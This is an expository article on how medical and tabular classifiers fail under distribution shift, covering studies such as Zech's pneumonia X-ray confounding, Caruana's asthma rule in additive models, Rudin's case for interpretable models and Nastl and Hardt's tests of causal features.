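*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case like the two-hospital example. The researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and then tested it on X-rays from Indiana University's patient network. Medical researchers call this external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place, time or population not used to build it.

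The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two original hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But the 0.931 was also a poor measure of how well the network did at either original hospital alone, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The combined score was higher than the score for either hospital alone because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%). About 91% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from the NIH, so a program given only the hospital each image came from can usually rank a positive X-ray above a negative one. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

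A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two original hospitals. It could do this even without the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to distinguish left from right, which differed between hospitals. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 73% of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

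The same network classified 95.6% of the X-rays from Indiana, and almost none of the others, as coming from Indiana. For networks like this one, the D in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is therefore at least about 0.95, so the bound allows almost any error rate in Indiana.

To check that differing pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied:

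| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the original hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates, the held-out score was almost the same as the score in Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the held-out score rose and the score in Indiana fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

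The original network may have benefited from training on both hospitals. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, compared with 0.756 for a network trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only at the NIH, though the intervals were again wide. The clearest harm was an inflated estimate of performance, because a hospital that relied on the AUC of 0.931 would have expected a much better classifier than it got.

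Zech and colleagues could not fully separate the causes. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than was used for the other hospitals' X-rays. Most of Mount Sinai's images also came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients.

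A classifier can fail on new data even when it is used only where it was trained. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Differences between patient populations within one institution can also affect a classifier's performance. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a classifier that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76 for one group of patients and 0.67 for another at the same institution.

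### Hip fractures and matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays, and it detected fractures in held-out images with an AUC of 0.78. Networks could also predict other variables from the X-rays, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered the image as a priority (0.79). Most of these variables were associated with fractures, so a network could do fairly well without detecting any broken bones. A developer who has no data from a second hospital can check for this by rearranging the data from the first.

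The researchers tested this by choosing patients without fractures who resembled the patients with fractures. In the matched test sets, the variables used for matching no longer helped predict who had a fracture.

| How the researchers chose the patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
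| Matched on patient variables and hospital variables, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

The network did no better than chance on the last test set. Almost all of its success had come from information about the patient and the hospital.

Some of that information is medically relevant, since older people and people who have recently fallen are more likely to have a fracture. But a radiologist usually knows the patient's age and history already. If the network's output reflects the same facts, the radiologist may count them twice and cannot tell how much of the output is new evidence.

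Badgeley and colleagues repeated the procedure on a hip-fracture network that William Gale and others had built. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched patients, although fewer variables were available for matching. Both networks were black boxes, but a test distinguished the one that depended on these variables from the one that apparently did not, without anyone having to read either network's decision rule. However, the researchers had to think of the right variables in advance, and the hospital had to have recorded them.

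### Do scores on old and new data rise together?

Defenders of testing can reply that classifiers that do better on the old data usually do better on new data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained models on one population, then plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from that population against its accuracy on data from a different one. The points fell close to a straight line for many kinds of shift between populations.

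The straight lines appear on a probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, a line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite photographs taken years after the training images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels each case like the most similar training examples, followed the same line as modern neural networks. Changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line.

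Accuracy may still fall, but a developer who knows how a few models perform on the new data can use the line to predict how others will perform there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of neural networks make the same prediction often follows a similar line, and a developer can measure that rate without labels for the new data.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how such lines could arise. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that every linear classifier trained on the old data then satisfies, approximately,

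probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old data has about 87.5% accuracy on the new data, and one with 90% has about 81.5%. The approximation improves in proportion to √d, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any particular classifier depends on. The movement therefore affects all the classifiers in about the same way.

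This assumption fails in the two-hospital example, where the shift affects the feature that one classifier depends on and the other ignores. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift. Training can produce the same effect without an adversary, by making the classifier depend on whatever was peculiar to the first hospital.

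Miller and colleagues found one of the exceptions in the Camelyon17 dataset, where a classifier has to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that did not contribute to its training. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained by others and retrained only the last layer of each, many times, for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained further versions with a penalty that pushed them to depend on different features. For most of the networks, versions that were more accurate at the original hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. In some cases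 the two accuracies rose together up to a point, after which further gains at the original hospitals came with losses at the new one. Inverse patterns also appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because of how they selected models. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own results. Discarding every model without a near-perfect score on the old data causes the same problem, because researchers then never test whether a model with a slightly lower score would have done better on new data.

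Among ordinarily trained versions, the differences in accuracy on the old data were small, and the pattern became obvious only with the penalty. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse patterns occur, but their results show that a developer cannot assume a positive relationship for a new task. They also doubt that more training data alone would help. If cows usually appear on grass in the source of the photographs, they will usually do so in a larger sample from it.

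In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question the benchmarks that produced the straight lines. They derived conditions under which a shift will expose a model's dependence on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still produced the line, which suggests that these benchmarks rarely contain the shifts that make shortcuts fail. If so, the lines describe what happens under milder shifts, and a hospital would need to know which sort of shift it faces before relying on the lines.

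Average accuracy can also hide groups of new cases on which models that did better on the old data do worse. Suppose a new model is 5 points more accurate than the old one on 80% of the new cases and 10 points less accurate on the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is still 2 points higher. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches the new data for such groups. The method found them in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the new data.

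A search for cases that break a trend might just collect mislabelled or unusually difficult examples. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong to avoid confusing difficulty with spurious correlation. They also report that the images within each group had recognisable content in common.

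Errors in the training labels can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy on new data negative. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's error on new data must be large.

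*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined the kind of shift that Zech and colleagues found, in which the relation between the label and the source of the data changes. It compared models by their accuracy on whichever group they handled worst. Across five training runs with different random seeds, this score on the old data did not reliably predict the score on the new data, though five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The size of the shift was a strong predictor of the score, which changed almost linearly as the researchers varied how strongly the label depended on the source.

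## What can developers learn by reading an interpretable model?

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project's researchers refused to use their most accurate models on patients.

### The pneumonia case

The researchers wanted to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. The model becomes a classifier once someone chooses the level of risk at which the hospital admits a patient.

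Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one of the project's datasets they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results. On another dataset the difference was only about 0.02.

The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was surprising because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors said the rule was probably true of the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients immediately, often to intensive care.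 Asthmatics probably also noticed breathing problems sooner and sought help earlier. The care was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

Nobody could read the networks, but the researchers were sure the networks had learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as deleting the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they did not know what else needed fixing. For example, if hospitals also gave pregnant women especially aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

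### Why a test would have rewarded the asthma rule

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die if they receive intensive care and 25% would die if the hospital sent them home. If every asthmatic in the records received intensive care, about 5% of the asthmatics in a held-out test set will have died. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them will therefore do much better on the test than one that predicts 25%, the risk if they were sent home. Caruana also points out in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that models get high test accuracy by predicting such patterns.

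External validation would probably not have exposed the problem either. The pneumonia data already came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*). The asthma rule would have improved the model's score at another hospital too, as long as that hospital also treated asthmatics aggressively.

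The rule would have become dangerous only when hospitals started using it to decide whom to admit. Some asthmatics would then have lost the care that had kept them alive, and the relation between asthma and death would have changed, a concept shift caused by the classifier itself. As Caruana points out, an insurance company could safely use the same model to forecast deaths, because its forecasts would not change how hospitals treat anyone.

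### How to read an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the dataset on which the networks had only a small advantage. It has 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each. They fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p.
- g converts the probability to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
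- β₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient.
- Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age. Logistic regression is the special case in which all these curves are straight lines.
- Each fᵢⱼ gives an extra contribution from a combination of two features.

The training procedure first fits and freezes the single-feature curves, then searches for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature curves and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a black-box method that combines many decision trees.

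A reader sees each single-feature term as a graph, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the risk score on the vertical. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a point above zero means higher risk than the baseline and a point below means lower risk. To get a prediction, the reader looks up the patient's value on every graph and adds the contributions.

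For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.20. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other terms contribute nothing, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a score of −2.20 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.85. The probability of death is then 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. A 40-year-old with the same fever has a score of −1.47 and a probability of about 19%.

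The pairwise terms appear as heat maps. The map for age and cancer shows that among patients with cancer the youngest have the highest risk, while among other patients risk rises with age. Separate graphs for age and cancer could not represent this, because the effect of age depends on whether the patient has cancer.

### What else the graphs revealed

The additive model had learned the asthma pattern too, and Caruana and colleagues found several other oddities in its graphs:

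| Pattern in the model | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death | These patients, like asthmatics, may get earlier and more aggressive care |
| Risk is flat for heart rates between 40 and 120 | The data contain no heart rates in this range, apparently because hospitals recorded normal rates as 0 |
| Risk jumps at age 67 | Retirement may change people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor |
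| Risk jumps at age 86 | Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model |
| Risk falls after age 100 | The model may have overfitted to a handful of patients |

The researchers of the 1990s had not noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. The networks had probably learned them, which would make the decision to reject the networks look even better. But people could also read the weights of the logistic regression that the researchers approved, and if it contained the same patterns, nobody noticed them.

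Lengerich and colleagues reanalysed the pneumonia data and found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. These effects did not depend on the type of model. Risk also fell when creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, rose above 5 mg/dL.

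The treatment explanation for asthma rests on the doctors' informed guess. Lengerich and colleagues could check a similar explanation for creatinine using a more recent intensive-care dataset that includes treatments. Risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6, which fits the idea that treatment lowered the sickest patients' risk. The researchers say only prospective studies could establish the cause.

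### Editing a model

An additive model sums separate terms, so a developer can change one without retraining the others. The developer can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a program called GAM Changer that lets doctors edit the graphs on a screen. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children. The physician made three changes to the graph for body temperature:

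- The graph had a peak of risk near 96°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line.
- Risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever-reducing drugs worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were.
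- Risk went up and down between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician required it never to fall as temperature rose, and the program found the smallest changes that achieved this.

After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's performance overall and for subgroups. It also shows what else the affected patients have in common. For example, an edit for very old patients mostly affects women, because women live longer. The program saves every version so that users can undo their changes.

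These safeguards cannot confirm that an edit is right. The performance figures come from the training data or a similar validation set, where a correct repair of the asthma term would look like a loss of accuracy. The records also cannot show how much risk asthma should add if they contain almost no asthmatics who went without treatment. Caruana gave the North Carolina Medical Journal a similar example. If a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, its data cannot show what would happen to those patients without it.

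Caruana recommends keeping suspicious features, such as asthma, in the model and editing them after training, rather than deleting them beforehand. Without the asthma column, a model could learn part of the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing, where a reader would be less likely to recognise it. Editing can also leave part of the pattern in place. If the model has divided the effect of aggressive treatment between asthma and chronic lung disease, correcting the asthma graph removes only part of that effect.

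### From a reason to a prediction of failure

The researchers' objection to the asthma rule depended on two premises:

1. The model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma.
2. Asthmatics in the data had a lower risk because hospitals treated them aggressively, and hospitals will now use the model's predictions to decide who gets that treatment.
3. Therefore, the model will underestimate the danger to asthmatics if hospitals send them home, and some of them may die as a result.

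Reading the model establishes only premise 1. Premise 2 came from the doctors and from the plan for using the model. Without premise 2, developers could not tell whether the asthma term was a fault, and for an insurer it would not be one. Premise 2 alone would tell them that the data could mislead a model, but not whether it had misled this one. The same was true of the scanner mark in the two-hospital example.

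A developer can also establish premise 1 for a black-box model by changing a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk falls, but they have to think of checking asthma first. An additive model has a graph for every feature it uses, including those nobody suspected, which is how Caruana and colleagues came across the patterns for chest pain and lung disease.

### When a reader finds nothing wrong

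If a reader finds a dangerous pattern in the model, the developer has a strong reason not to use the model until someone has fixed the pattern. The model may still contain dangerous patterns that the reader missed.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how likely a model is to be dangerous after reviewers object to it or raise no objections. Suppose that 30% of models for some task contain a dangerous pattern, and that reviewers notice it in 70% of those models and wrongly object to 5% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to 86%. A review without objections lowers it to 12%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. If reviewers notice only 20% of dangerous patterns, a review without objections lowers the probability only to about 27%.

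Reviewers can miss a pattern because the model is too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Their paper discusses only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Reviewers can also see a pattern without knowing whether it is dangerous, as with the jump in risk at age 86.

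Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. If that is even roughly true, a reviewer who finds no such problems in a model has probably missed some.

### Testing the judgement of experts

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, tested whether experts' knowledge can make a model work better when the data change. They trained a model of 126 rules to predict death, using the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Each rule picks out a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure. They then asked 15 clinicians to judge, without seeing the actual death rates, whether each group had a higher or lower risk than patients in general, which took the average clinician about 41 minutes.

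The researchers then looked at the rules where the clinicians' judgments differed most from the data. One difference led them to an error in how the hospital's database recorded coma scores, which measure how well a patient responds to speech and other stimuli. Staff could not assess patients with breathing tubes, so the database gave these patients the lowest possible score, as if they were gravely ill. But 19% of the patients with breathing tubes died, compared with 28% of patients who had low scores and no tube.

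Next, Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules with the most disagreement. This made the model less accurate on held-out patients from the original data, but more accurate on the same patients after the database's managers recoded some of the variables, and on new patients from the following four years. A developer who looked only at the original test would have kept the rules that later reduced accuracy.

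In the same experiment, the clinicians overestimated the risk associated with being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the risk associated with some abnormal blood results. When the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which the clinicians agreed most closely with the data, the model performed worse on the later data.

The developer therefore has to decide how far to trust the experts. Gennatas and colleagues note that a validation set with the same correlations as the training data cannot help with this, because given enough cases, ignoring the experts will always score better on it. The developer needs data from a changed population, ideally from another institution, but all the data in this experiment came from one hospital.

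### Features that matter without predicting anything

A reader may also object to a feature that the model uses for a good reason. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions despite being unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model may use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is high for someone that old. A doctor who knows that age does not affect the disease might see its large weight and mistakenly reject the model.

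The simplest version has two features, x₁ and x₂. Let y be the outcome, let x₂ be noise that is independent of y, and let x₁ = y − x₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly. Both features have a weight of 1, although x₂ by itself carries no information about y. Deleting x₂ makes the model worse, so a developer cannot identify a suppressor by checking whether accuracy falls without it.

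Haufe and colleagues conclude that interpreting even a simple model requires knowing how the features in its training data are related. The same weight would mean something different if x₁ and x₂ were independent, because each would contribute its own information about the outcome.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy called PatternGAM, which is designed to give no importance to features unrelated to the outcome. It would not have flagged the asthma term as a mistake, because asthma was associated with survival in the data. A suppressor can also cause errors under distribution shift. If blood pressure rises more slowly with age in the new population, the model will overcorrect for age.

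### Equally accurate models with different graphs

Developers can train additive models in many ways, which may produce conflicting graphs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several training methods on ten datasets, including the pneumonia data. The best four methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

The COMPAS dataset contains records of criminal defendants in Florida, including whether they reoffended. Race had almost no effect on the predicted risk in a model trained with one method, but a strong effect in a model trained with splines, which are smooth curves. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.745 and 0.743. The models also differed in whether a defendant's length of stay affected the prediction.

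Each graph still accurately describes its own model, so the disagreement does not undermine premise 1. But it does mean that a reader cannot treat one model's graph as a fact about defendants or patients. It also lets a developer train several models and present the one with the most reassuring graphs.

A flat graph for race may be falsely reassuring. The method that found almost no effect tends to rely on a few strong features, and Chang and colleagues warn that such a method can move the effect of race into correlated features, such as a person's postcode, where a reader would not recognise it. They recommend methods that spread the effect across all relevant features, because these are more likely to reveal bias.

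The training method also determines how much detail a graph can show. In one intensive-care dataset, someone had replaced missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so risk drops sharply at exactly 332. A method based on decision trees showed the drop, but splines smoothed it away. But when Chang and colleagues simulated data in which risk changed smoothly with blood pressure, the tree-based methods produced sudden jumps.

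Pairwise terms add another ambiguity, because a developer can move part of a single-feature curve into a pairwise term without changing any prediction. For any function h,

f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − h(x₁)]

The two sides give every patient the same risk, but the graphs for x₁ can look completely different. In an intensive-care example cited in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), the graph for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed significantly when researchers moved as much of the effect as possible into the single-feature curves. Before comparing two such models, a reader has to make sure that both divide the effects in the same way.

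## Do interpretable models hold up better when the data change?

Defenders of interpretable models claim that people can check them more easily than black boxes, and that they lose less accuracy when the data change. These two claims are easy to confuse. In the two-hospital example, the rule "follow the scanner mark" is as short and readable as "follow the sign of disease", yet it fails at hospital B. Its readability may help a developer spot the fault, but does not make the rule more accurate there.

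Neither claim would count for much if interpretable models were far less accurate to begin with.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that developers must always give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. The claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that careful developers working with such data usually find little difference in accuracy between neural networks and much simpler methods, such as short rule lists.

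Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a list of three rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

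CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind can take impractically long to solve, but CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to enter data wrongly. If they enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. Not every error changes the prediction, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes affected bail decisions.

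Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best machine-learned black box. Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well, and a credit-scoring competition in which interpretable models did as well as black boxes.

Interpretability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were simple.

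The pneumonia project is a partial counterexample, because its neural networks clearly beat logistic regression on one dataset. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks might need a black box, but reports never having encountered such a task.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin explains why accurate interpretable models should be common by using the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A model f belongs to the set if

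ê(f) ≤ ê* + ε

Here ê(f) is the model's measured error, ê* is the error of a strong black-box method, and ε is the extra error that the developer will tolerate, perhaps one percentage point. The argument then has three steps:

1. A finite dataset often leaves room for many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions.
2. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes models that simpler functions can approximate well.
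3. An accurate and interpretable model therefore probably exists, although finding it may be difficult.

Step 2 is a conjecture, because a large Rashomon set could consist entirely of complicated models. Rudin points out that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data, but this supports only step 1. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that had almost identical scores, and none of them was interpretable.

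The argument also concerns accuracy in only one population. If the scanner-mark rule and the sign-of-disease rule were equally accurate at hospital A, both would belong to the Rashomon set there. Both are interpretable, so a preference for interpretable models would not help the developer choose between them.

Rudin proposes a policy that would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. To apply it, a regulator would have to decide in which population the two models must perform equally well.

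### A benchmark of interpretable methods

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data. They included no black-box models, so their results cannot show whether interpretability reduces accuracy. They cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and others that found strong evidence against such a reduction, although it focused on additive models.

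Seven of the 16 methods were classifiers, and Billa and colleagues tested them on 79 two-class datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a modern form of additive model, had a slight lead. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, did poorly on most datasets. The results of the other five overlapped too much to rank them reliably. Dataset properties such as size were also little help in predicting which method would do best, so a developer has to try several.

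The researchers also created a label shift by changing the proportion of positive cases in the test set by a factor of up to two. For example, if 30% of the cases in a dataset were positive, the test set could have 60% and the rest of the data 20%. The classifiers' rankings still overlapped. This mild kind of shift would not expose a rule such as "follow the scanner mark".

Interpretable methods evidently vary in how well they hold up when the data change. Among methods that predict a number instead of a class, decision trees and one kind of polynomial model fell in the rankings when the test cases came from a range of outcomes missing from the training data, while explainable boosting machines stayed near the top.

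### Do good reasons travel?

People who inspect a model usually approve of features that cause the outcome and distrust features that are merely correlated with it. Causal theory offers some support for this. If the data include all the direct causes of an outcome, and the way those causes produce the outcome stays the same, then a model that uses only those causes can achieve the lowest worst-case error across all the populations that arbitrary changes to the features could create.

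In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several populations, so the researchers could train models on some and test them on others. In a task about diagnosed diabetes, for example, the populations were racial groups.

Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the features of each task by their relation to the outcome:

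- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes these were education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- Arguably causal features include the causal ones and others that may influence the outcome, such as obesity and diet, which diabetes can also affect.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease.

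The researchers trained about 42,000 models with many methods, including boosted trees and neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate in both the old and new populations, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common class for everyone.

Restricting models to causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. Models with all features had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy than causal models in seven tasks. Causal models had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and did so by predicting the most common class. In all five tasks with features that the researchers classed as anti-causal, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population.

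Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, give figures for the same three sets of features. Their results for boosted trees were:

| Features used | Accuracy in old populations | Accuracy in new populations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. In the new populations, a standard neural network scored slightly higher with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%).

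Nastl and Hardt had probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models to see whether this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, produced exceptions. Models for this task did better in the new population without the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, so these exceptions do not favour causal features.

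These experiments tested whether developers should keep only the features with a causal justification, a judgement that a reader might make about interpretable models or black boxes. They did not compare the two kinds of model. A developer who deleted the features without one from an additive model would probably have lost accuracy on most of these tasks. Gennatas and colleagues got a similar result in their hospital experiment when they kept only the rules on which clinicians agreed most closely with the data.

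### How dropping features can lose accuracy everywhere

Suppose smoking can cause a lung disease, and the disease can cause coughing. The disease affects 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and 90% of people with the disease cough, compared with 10% of people without it.

A classifier that uses only smoking predicts "no disease" for everyone, because even smokers are more likely to be healthy than ill. A classifier that also uses coughing predicts disease for anyone who coughs. Now suppose the share of smokers rises from 50% in the old population to 90% in the new one:

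| Features used | Accuracy with 50% smokers | Accuracy with 90% smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking only | 70% | 62% |
| Smoking and coughing | 90% | 90% |

Dropping the non-causal feature lowers accuracy in both populations and makes it less stable. The two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. Smokers who cough, for example, are equally likely to have the disease in both. Nastl and Hardt observe that when this is true, the best classifier for one population is also the best for the other. A developer should then use all the features to get as close to that classifier as possible.

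Reddy and colleagues offer another explanation: hidden causes whose frequency varies between populations. Suppose air pollution, which nobody recorded, also causes the disease. The risk for smokers then differs between a clean city and a dirty one, so a model that uses only smoking will be wrong in at least one of them. A feature that reveals something about pollution, such as a person's address, can reduce this error even if it doesn't cause the disease. But its relationship to the disease may differ in a new city, so including it can also add error.

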